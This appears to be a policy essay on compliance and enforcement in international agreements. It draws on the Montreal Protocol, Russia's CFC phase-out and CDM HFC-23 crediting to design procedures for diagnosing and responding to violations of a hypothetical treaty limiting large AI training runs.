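Under the Montreal Protocol, Russia had to stop making and using CFCs and several related chemicals by 1 January 1996. The treaty did not class it as a developing country, so it was supposed to pay into the Multilateral Fund and could not draw on it. *Compliance and Transition* (Werksman, 1996) recounts that Russia warned the other members in October 1994 that it might miss the deadline. In May 1995 it said so formally, together with Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine. It wanted up to five more years, financial help, and no new limits on its exports.

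Russia called the collapse of the Soviet Union "beyond doubt a case of force majeure". It also argued that the Soviet Union, not Russia, had ratified the treaty. That argument was weak, because Russia had ratified the stricter 1990 amendment within a month of the Soviet Union's end.

Russia's claim that it could not comply was partly true. It had met its earlier targets only because its economy had slumped, and its factories had not switched to other chemicals. But an expert panel noted that doing nothing might speed up the phase-out, because companies that depended on the chemicals would go out of business. Russia could therefore have complied, much as State A could have cut the power to its data centre, but thousands of people would have lost their jobs.

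The Implementation Committee, a group of ten member states, considers such cases and advises the full meeting of the parties. Under the treaty's non-compliance procedure, a state can report itself if it cannot comply despite its "best bona fide efforts". Russia had not formally invoked this rule, but the committee treated Russia's statement as a self-report, so the committee could take up the case without anyone accusing Russia of cheating. Russia and Bulgaria both had seats on the committee at the time.

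The committee did not examine the legal excuses in detail. In August 1995 it decided that a recent Russian decree was a first step but not enough to base a decision on, and asked for production figures and a timetable. Russian officials said the figures were spread among several agencies, so the committee offered help collecting them. It also warned that it might recommend trade restrictions. It left the request for extra time to the full meeting, which did not set a new deadline either.

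In December 1995 the parties adopted the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18* over Russia's objection. It recommended aid, but made payment conditional on Russia settling with the committee any questions about its data and conduct. It also allowed Russia to export to industrialised members among the former Soviet republics, provided nobody resold the chemicals. The wording did not make clear whether Russia could still sell to developing countries, and the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/31* shows that Russia's export controls, which began in July 1996, allowed such sales.

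The parties continued to tie aid to conduct for years. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision X/26* of 1998, Russia would receive aid and be treated as a party in good standing as long as it worked towards and met its targets. If it failed, the parties would consider trade measures to cut off the supply of CFCs.

### How production ended

The money came from the Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund for environmental projects, and the World Bank managed it. The World Bank's *Implementation Completion Report* (2004) puts the grant at $52 million, in three instalments, and the companies' own contributions at $24 million. At first the project paid makers of aerosols and refrigerators to stop using CFCs, but they were reluctant to switch while Russian plants still sold CFCs cheaply. In October 1998 Russia therefore signed a separate agreement, worth about $27 million,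 to close the CFC plants. Donors paid the companies only after inspectors confirmed the closures, according to edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances*, and the World Bank was to monitor the sites for five more years.

Russia's production rose from 14,196 tonnes in 1998 to 28,975 in 2000, with each chemical weighted by the damage it does to ozone. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIII/17* records that Russia missed its targets for 1999 and 2000. The companies may have been selling all they could before closing, or hoping that higher output would attract more compensation. CFC production stopped on 20 December 2000, and the figures for 2001 confirmed that Russia had stopped both making and using the chemicals.

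This was a success, but it is hard to say how much the aid contributed. In 1995 the head of the expert group expected a delay of up to four years if Russia got no financial help. Russia was almost five years late even with help. The forecast may have been too optimistic, and the money for closing plants arrived late. The plants closed about two years after the agreement to fund their closure, which suggests that paying for closure worked better than relying on users to switch.

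*A strategic theory of international environmental assistance*, a 2015 study of projects financed by the Global Environment Facility, combines a model of donors and recipients with a statistical test. It attributes the success of aid to changes in governments' incentives rather than to the capacity the aid builds. This would fit Russia, whose companies already knew how to close a plant.

### Paying by the tonne

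The Clean Development Mechanism, the Kyoto Protocol's scheme for earning emission credits in developing countries, shows how paying for results can go wrong. Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a waste gas, HFC-23, which the scheme's rules treated as 11,700 times as harmful to the climate as carbon dioxide. A plant could burn the gas and sell credits for the avoided emissions, and those credits could be worth more than the refrigerant. The CDM Meth Panel's *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams"*, written by the scheme's technical advisers in 2010, counted 22 such projects, which had received 52% of all credits issued.

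The scheme's designers foresaw the danger and admitted only plants that had operated for at least three years between 2000 and 2004. They also used each plant's past figures to cap the amount of HCFC-22 for which it could claim credits and the share of waste gas it could claim. These caps limited the credits plants could claim, but managers could also use them to work out how much refrigerant and waste gas to produce for the largest payment.

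Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010) examined the records of 19 projects, including about 160 monitoring reports. Most plants produced waste gas at or just above the maximum share for which they could claim credits, although the share they produced had varied much more before the scheme. Two plants produced much less waste gas per tonne of refrigerant while they had no allowance left for the year and could earn nothing from it.

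At one of these plants, in Changshu, China, the waste share fell to an average of 1.1% over five months, compared with 1.64% in its best year before the scheme. For every 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant, that is 110 tonnes of waste gas instead of 164. Burning the extra 54 tonnes would have earned about 630,000 credits, so the plant had a strong reason to produce more waste gas when it could claim them.

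Comparing a plant with itself is a good test because its location and owner stay the same. The technical panel also noted that the Changshu plant's output was in its normal range during those five months, so the plant was not idle. But only two plants allowed this comparison, and waste can also vary with the catalyst's age. Production levels are further evidence. The panel found that twelve plants stopped making HCFC-22 when they reached their cap, and Carbon Market Watch describes one that started again on the first day of the next crediting year.

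*Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011), a peer-reviewed article, reached the same conclusions, though also from the projects' own data. The scheme had some benefit, since some plants burned waste gas above their cap without earning credits for it. Its board suspended the crediting method in 2010, but by then the plants had received a large share of the 476 million credits that Carbon Market Watch (2011) expected them to earn by 2012. Credits caused similar trouble in Russia, where Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports that waste gases at two plants rose dramatically after crediting began in 2008.

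### Why a donor finds it hard to refuse

Tighter caps might not have been enough. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Calel, 2011) uses a simple game to argue that the scheme's board could not credibly threaten to withhold credits, even from a project it knew was harmful.

Suppose a company can earn $10 million from a clean business or $8 million from a plant that emits 100 units of gas. A $5 million burner would cut the plant's emissions to 10 units and earn credits worth $20 million. With the burner and credits, the plant earns $23 million, so the company prefers it to the clean business. The board that issues the credits would like to announce that it will refuse them. But once the plant is running, paying would cut emissions from 100 units to 10, so the board pays. The company foresees this and builds the plant. Emissions end up 10 units higher than they would have been without the scheme,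 because the company would then have chosen the clean business.

In Calel's model, repeating the game does not help, because the company does best by building every time. The model fits new plants better than the existing ones that the scheme accepted. The suspension in 2010 also shows that the board could sometimes refuse. Calel concludes that either the board needs a way to commit itself to withholding credits, or a multilateral fund should pay for such reductions directly.

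A donor to State A could face the same problem. If it stops paying for the regulator after a missed target, nobody watches the data centre. The donor could instead keep paying the inspectors and threaten to withhold aid that monitoring doesn't depend on, such as a grant for a new ministry building.

### Four ways to pay

| Method | Advantage | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditions before payment | The state has to act first | It passes a law and ignores it, or is too poor to start |
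| Payment in stages | Donors can stop after a failure | They keep paying to protect what they have already spent |
| Payment by result | No result, no money | The state manipulates whatever donors measure |
| Help in kind | It is harder to divert than cash | The helpers do the work, then leave |

Requiring a state to act before it is paid makes sense for tasks that a weak state can manage, such as supplying data. In 1995 the Implementation Committee had Mauritania warned that if it did not report its figures for the base year, it could lose its developing-country status and therefore its access to the Fund. Such a threat is reasonable only if the state can obtain the figures, which is why the Fund also paid for surveys.

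Payment in stages limits what donors can lose, but does not recover what they have already spent. One Russian maker of medical aerosols installed equipment paid for by the GEF but kept using CFCs. The World Bank thought Russia should return at least part of that money.

Payment by result is safest if the recipient cannot inflate the quantity it is paid for. The HFC-23 plants could, because they controlled how much waste they made. If donors paid State A for each suspicious customer it reported, it could report harmless ones. Donors could instead run 20 covert test rentals a year and pay $200,000 for each one the regulator catches. State A could then earn at most $4 million a year, and only by catching tests the donors had set.

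Seconded inspectors are the clearest example of help in kind. They are of little use to a government that only wants money, but they may end up replacing the state's own staff. In Russia, the project office took over regulatory work and treaty reporting as one government agency after another withdrew. When the project ended, the World Bank doubted that the government would maintain the capacity the project had built.

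A sensible mixture for State A would be to lend inspectors at once, pay for local trainees after parliament passes the know-your-customer law, and base the later instalments on the results of the covert tests. Each inspector should work alongside a trainee and leave on a fixed date.

### Does help remove the excuse?

Help might be useful even if it doesn't prevent another violation, because that violation would be better evidence that the state chose to break the agreement. For example, a state that has been given inspectors can no longer say it has none. Experience with the ozone treaty only partly supports this.

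In August 1995, 45 developing countries had not reported their data for 1993, and UNEP, the UN's environment programme, was helping 29 of them. Sixteen were still carrying out their surveys, and four had only just finished their national plans and had the data ready. The other nine had weaker excuses. Guatemala's government had changed. Senegal, Seychelles, Sudan, Swaziland and Uganda had the data but were slow to send it. Fiji, Panama and Zambia did not answer reminders, even though projects to strengthen their ozone offices were under way.

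So help made the failures easier to interpret. Five countries had their data, so a missing survey could no longer explain their delay, although a disorganised ministry still could. The committee also found that consultants had often collected the first figures, which left local officials unable to repeat the work. A donor that saw only the finished survey would have thought these countries more capable than they were.

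A failed inspection is stronger evidence of deliberate violation after a state's regulator has been trained, but only if the training worked. Suppose a defecting state fails an inspection 90% of the time, and training cuts an honest state's failure rate from 60% to 20%. A failed inspection then raises the probability of defection from 20% to 53%. But if there is a 40% chance that the training had no effect, the probability rises only to 38%. The compliance body should therefore test the regulator after the training, before treating another failure as deliberate.

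### Who would pay for AI regulators?

Guterres has proposed a general fund for AI capacity. A country could spend that aid on training developers and still have nobody to inspect its data centres, so a fund for data-centre regulators would need narrower rules.

Suppose 40 host states each needed $5 million a year. The $200 million total would be less than the annual budget of the Multilateral Fund for ozone protection, which averages about $320 million. Wealthy governments could pay, as they do for that fund, or the agreement could put a levy on chips. On sales of 4 million H100s at $30,000 each, a levy of $50 per chip would raise the whole amount and add less than 0.2% to the price. Revenue would also rise as the number of chips to monitor grew. Fines would be a worse source, since in Urpelainen's model a donor that profits from failures has less reason to prevent them.

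The ozone treaty's rules on extra costs and cut-off dates would carry over fairly well to an AI agreement. The fund could pay for inspectors, secure storage for logs and covert tests, but not for data centres or their power supply. It could cover sites that existed when negotiations began and leave host states to charge the owners of newer ones for inspections. State C would then have to find the money to inspect its planned data centres before it approved them, instead of building first and asking for help later.

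### Chips as a reward

Poorer states may want computing power more than they want inspectors, so an agreement could offer them chips for joining or for passing their tests. But a chip that a hospital uses one day can train a prohibited model the next. Help for refrigerator factories mostly did not carry this risk, because a factory that has switched away from CFCs can hardly go back once nobody makes them. A reward of 1,000 H100s would cost about $30 million and could reach the limit on training runs in about a month.

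Smaller instalments would help at first, because fifty chips would take about 19 months to reach the limit. But after twenty such instalments, the state would again have 1,000 chips. Donors can stop future deliveries after a violation, but they cannot easily take back chips they already sent. The recipient could also sell those chips to smugglers.

Donors could offer computing time in a monitored data centre abroad instead, and cut it off if the state broke the agreement. The state might object that this would let foreigners see its work and shut it down. It could also move its ordinary work to that data centre, freeing its own chips for a secret training run. Any reward in computing power should therefore wait until inspectors have counted the state's chips and can monitor how it uses them.

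## What procedure would an AI agreement need?

Before a compliance body can lend inspectors or impose a penalty, somebody has to investigate the violation and reach a decision. Researchers who design AI agreements have written far more about detecting violations than about this stage. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals in July 2026, but their analysis stopped at detection. They left open what should trigger a response, who would run the controls, and how the parties would settle disputes.

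### Enforcement in the existing proposals

Scher and colleagues wrote enforcement articles for their draft agreement. A council makes the main decisions. At first its only members are the United States and China, and both must agree before it acts. A party that suspects a violation notifies the accused state, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain itself. If the explanation is unconvincing, the council can call a challenge inspection, which is a visit at short notice to a suspected site. The host state must let the inspectors in within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which range up to military strikes on AI hardware. These measures do not include advice or money for a state that was unable to comply.

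The draft also requires the parties to assume that any unauthorised run above the limit is an attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans at every mental task. This would apply even if State A's anonymous customer had trained a model to read X-rays. Other parties could then attack the data centre as a last resort, though they would have to stop once the run had ended. The presumption concerns the purpose of the run, not the government's motive, but the data centre could be attacked whatever that motive was.

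State B would be safer if it sat on the council, because it could veto both an inspection of its hidden facility and a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to check compliance independently. Any party could also take protective action without the council's permission, subject to later review. Enforcement against one of the two leading powers would therefore depend mostly on the other.

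*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) considers a more modest bargain, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let monitors follow them. The parties would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and on graduated consequences, which might include extra inspections or the loss of market access. Fixing the consequences early leaves less room for bargaining once everyone knows who is accused. But negotiators cannot foresee every case, and a list that mentioned only the size of a run would treat State A and State B alike. Negotiators could instead attach heavier consequences to facts that inspectors can check, such as falsified logs or a refusal to stop the run.

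### Five responses to an unclear finding

Baker and colleagues list five responses to inconclusive evidence, from mildest to most severe. Suppose the compliance body finds inconclusive evidence of both runs while they are in progress. In State A, a power meter shows computing that no declared work explains. In State B, satellite images show an undeclared building with heavy cooling equipment.

The body would begin by requesting clarification. Studies of arms control recommend a standing commission of experts for this, to clear up misunderstandings promptly. State A's four officials would forward the request to the company and perhaps miss the deadline, and their late reply would show that the ministry cannot see customer records. State B's foreign ministry would probably reply on time that the building is a cryptocurrency mine. That reply would commit State B to a specific account that inspectors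 can check, and it would be useful evidence later if it were false.

In a focused investigation, the body uses more inspectors, interviews and satellite images to examine the site in question. State A would probably welcome the inspectors, who might learn within days that the company had never identified its customer and that no law required it to. State B might offer tours of its declared data centres while delaying access to the building. Baker and colleagues point out that the cost of these investigations gives states a reason to be careful. That incentive would have little effect in State A, which has no legal means of making the company keep better records, so the body should pay for the inspectors there.

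More intrusive checks reduce confidentiality. A compliance test would ideally produce only a yes or a no, to protect commercial and military secrets. The body could ask for more detailed results and then let more people examine the work, starting with the state's own staff and perhaps ending with foreign inspectors who read the code. State A's government has few secrets in the data centre, though the company's lawful customers might object. State B would cite military secrecy, and so might an innocent state with a military data centre. Refusing to show code is therefore weak evidence of motive, though a state would find it harder to explain refusing a yes-or-no test.

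The body could also demand a precautionary pause, with the state switching off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation. State A could enforce a pause by cutting the power. This would stop the anonymous run. Lawful customers would ask for refunds, so inspectors could look for a customer who didn't. State B might switch off its declared data centres and leave the hidden one running. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a pause gives assurance only about declared chips. But if State B agreed to pause its supposed cryptocurrency mine, thermal images could show whether the building had cooled.

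Partial penalties are the last response. When the enforcing states are unsure, they impose part of a penalty, or impose it with some probability. This is meant to stop a state from committing several ambiguous violations that add up to a serious one. Suppose State B commits four, and each leaves the body 40% sure that it cheated. If the body waits for 75% certainty, it may never act. If it imposes 40% of the penalty each time, State B receives the equivalent of 1.6 full penalties. The body would learn little from how the states react, since State A and State B might both pay under protest. Extra inspections would be a better partial penalty for State A than a fine, because they would at least improve its controls.

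### A training run can finish before the diagnosis

State B's two-month run would end long before the Kyoto or FATF procedures produced a result, and even the OPCW's deadline for Syria was 90 days.

The timetable of Scher and colleagues is much faster. If another party complained on the first day of State B's run, inspectors would arrive a week later, after five days for an explanation, one for the council to agree on an inspection and one for access. State B's 20,000 chips perform about 7 × 10^23 operations a day, so they would pass the limit on the second day and reach five times the limit by the time inspectors arrived, but would have completed only an eighth of the planned run. State A's customer has a tenth as many chips and would have reached half the limit, so inspectors could stop that run before it broke the rule.

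These figures assume that somebody notices on the first day. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues for inspectors who work alongside staff in labs and data centres, question them and examine the hardware. Such inspectors could quickly spot State A's unexplained customer, but they would not be at a site that State B had hidden.

The time available may also shrink while an agreement is in force. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two countries that pause frontier development, one of them six months behind the other. Both keep adding chips, so a secret advance gets faster the longer the pause lasts. The trailing country would need 12 months to catch up with a paused leader at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months after two years. A shorter warning time requires more monitoring, and after about 19 months the necessary monitoring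 costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring would delay that point to almost 32 months. These numbers are illustrative and depend on assumed payoffs.

Gan subtracts any delay in responding from the time available. If the compliance body spent three months on a diagnosis before anyone could act, interpolating between Gan's figures suggests that cooperation would fail after about seven months instead of 19. A diagnosis would therefore do much less harm if the response did not have to wait for it.

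A state might also leave the agreement before a slow inquiry ended. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice and make the departing state give up or disable its large groups of chips. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends only four months, because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long and members may need to respond to a rival outside the agreement. State B could use the same withdrawal clause to leave before a verdict.

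### Stop the computing, then ask why

One answer is to contain a violation first and diagnose it later. The compliance body has the suspected chips switched off whatever the cause, then decides whether to help the state or penalize it. To order the pause, it needs to establish only that nobody can account for the computing, and with less certainty than it would need for sanctions.

A pause can still be expensive. If State A's data centre rents out 10,000 chips at $2 an hour, two weeks without power would cost the company $6.7 million, which is more than the country needs to spend on policing the site for a year. Pausing only the 2,000 suspicious chips would cost $1.3 million. A competitor could also raise false alarms to do damage. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement, and the body could compensate the owner if an alarm proved false.

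Once a training run has finished, a pause can only prevent the next one. State A's government learned about its violation months later, when the customer had presumably taken the model away. Daley warns that a regime that detects a run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

The timetable below shows how the steps might fit together, using the draft agreement's deadlines for explanations and access. The 30-day limit comes from another provision of the draft, which lets the head of the technical staff tighten certain rules in an emergency for up to 30 days, unless the council agrees to an extension.

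| Time after the first report | Step | What the body must establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At once | Order the state to preserve records and explain | A credible reason for suspicion |
| Within 7 days | Inspect, and pause the chips concerned | Computing that nobody can account for |
| Within 30 days | Publish an expert report, or let the pause lapse | Whether a run broke the limit, and who controlled it |
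| Within 90 days | Offer help, impose a penalty, or both | Why the state failed |

Without the order to preserve records, State B could use the pause to alter its logs. The last deadline is the least certain, since none of the older regimes has reliably diagnosed violations so quickly. If the body misses it, the chips could run again under resident inspectors while State B's motive remains undetermined.

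State A would also need a law that lets officials order a pause, because cutting the power to a whole building is a poor substitute. The agreement could require every host state to pass such a law before accepting large numbers of chips.

### Who should judge, and on what evidence?

Governments are the obvious judges because they would have to carry out any penalty, but they are likely to protect their allies. Independent experts would be less partisan, but a government may ignore a ruling from people who do not answer to it. Finke discusses a similar problem with how to decide when to relax the limits on AI. If an expert council had to estimate the overall danger, governments that weighed the risks differently might see its judgement as a loss of sovereignty. Finke therefore considers giving the council narrower technical questions.

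The same division could work for violations. Experts would establish how large the run was, who controlled the chips, and whether the regulator could have seen the records. Governments would then choose the response. To prevent vetoes, the experts' findings could stand unless all the governments rejected them. World Trade Organization rulings work in much this way. However, great powers might refuse to join an AI agreement on those terms.

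The agreement could also separate the people who help from the people who judge, as Kyoto did with its two branches. A state is more likely to admit that its regulator is failing if the listener cannot punish it. But the judges would then lack some of the best evidence of incapacity. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) leans towards a joint approach, with reviews that track both compliance and promises to build capacity. As a compromise, the agreement could keep requests for help confidential unless a state claims incapacity as an excuse. The state would then have to give the judges the whole file.

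The parties must also decide who has to prove what. A presumption against the host state would save time, but State A cannot prove anything about a customer it never identified. It would be fairer for the body to prove that a run took place and for the state to prove any inability it claims. Before imposing the heaviest penalties, the body should also have to prove that the government ordered the run or knowingly allowed it. If neither side can prove its case, the state could keep its chips under closer inspection, without the body classifying the violation as deliberate or not.

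Motive is harder to investigate confidentially than the run. A yes-or-no test could show that a run exceeded 10^24 operations, but not whether a minister ignored a warning. Investigators would have to read memos and interview officials to establish that. Scher and colleagues would pass everything the technical staff receive to the United States and China, so that neither had to trust a ruling it could not check. State A's foreign cloud company might object to sharing its customer records with two great powers. For the most sensitive technical assessments, Daley prefers a panel that both sides trust. The panel would publish its conclusions and how uncertain they are, while protecting its methods.

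Governments may disagree about access even when they want an agreement. Daley recalls that in the 1963 talks on a complete nuclear test ban, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. They eventually signed a treaty that did not ban underground tests, the ones that needed inspectors. Negotiators on AI might similarly agree on measures to detect violations but leave out the access needed to explain them.

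### Is a diagnosis worth attempting?

One objection is that no committee can force a major power to do anything. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* presents nuclear arms control as a good model for governing AI but questions its value for enforcement. Finke expects great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations, unless members can switch off each other's chips. Military strikes are a poor option if State B has nuclear weapons.

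Some researchers would solve this with hardware. Members could hold keys to one another's data centres, or chips could stop working unless several governments renewed their licences. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cautions that treaty proposals depend on controls that do not yet meet the required standard. Older chips in a hidden facility would not have these locks. A government may also fear that a rival would use its key during an unrelated crisis.

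The other members could also respond without coercing State B, by resuming their own development. Gan's model relies on this threat. The threat might deter State B if the violation were discovered early enough, but carrying it out would end the restraint the agreement was meant to secure. The objection is therefore largely right about a determined great power. The procedure would still give other governments an early finding they could act on, and would be more useful against the many host states that depend on imported chips.

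Another worry is that governments will apply the label according to their alliances. The nuclear record supports this, since South Korea escaped a finding that Romania had received for a smaller experiment. Fixed consequences and published expert reports would make favouritism more visible, but governments could still vote to protect their allies. Containing violations first would reduce the damage, because an ally's chips would be shut off under the same rule as a rival's. The body could also publish its reasons, so the next state could demand the same treatment.

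The most radical alternative is to ignore motive and let states use large numbers of chips only while inspectors can verify control over them. Koopmanschap and Barten start from a similar principle, that any capacity large enough to violate the agreement must be under control. If verification fails, the operator switches the hardware off. When one secret model could be catastrophic, it makes little sense to leave unverified chips running just because their owner means well.

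This is a convincing rule for deciding which chips may run, but even with the known chips switched off, the body would have to decide whether to pay for State A's regulator and whether to penalise State B. State A might lose its largest foreign investment because it lacks eight trained officials, and other small states might stay out of the agreement to avoid the same loss. State B could pass the inspection, get its declared chips back and keep the model it had trained in secret. The rule would also do nothing about a facility that inspectors had not found.
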